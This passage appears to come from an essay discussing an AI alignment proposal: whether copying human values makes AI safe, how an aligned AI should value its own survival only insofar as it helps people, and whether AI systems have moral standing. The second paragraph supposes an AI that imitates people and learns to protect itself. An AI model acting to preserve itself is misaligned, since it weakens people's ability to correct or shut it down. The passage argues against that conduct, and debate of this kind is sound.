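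One critic objected that copying human values would not make an AI safe, because those values include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe. The critic added that concern for everyone is a late and unusual development. The reply was that the definition of human values covers only what the great majority of people share. But the same drives once supported slavery and later supported its abolition, so the shared values may give little guidance on some of the most important moral questions.

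The proposal avoids part of the critic's objection because it doesn't ask an AI to want for itself what people want for themselves. A hungry person wants to eat, while an aligned AI should want people to be fed. People also want to survive, but the AI should value its own survival only as far as that helps people. An AI that only imitated people would learn to protect itself, which would make it less useful to us even though it would be more like us.

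According to the proposal, AI systems should have no moral standing because human moral feelings evolved for dealing with other evolved beings and misfire when people apply them to machines. Dale and Saad point out that evolutionary reasoning could lead to the opposite conclusion. If people are biased against digital minds only because of the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors, that bias is no evidence about whether digital minds matter.
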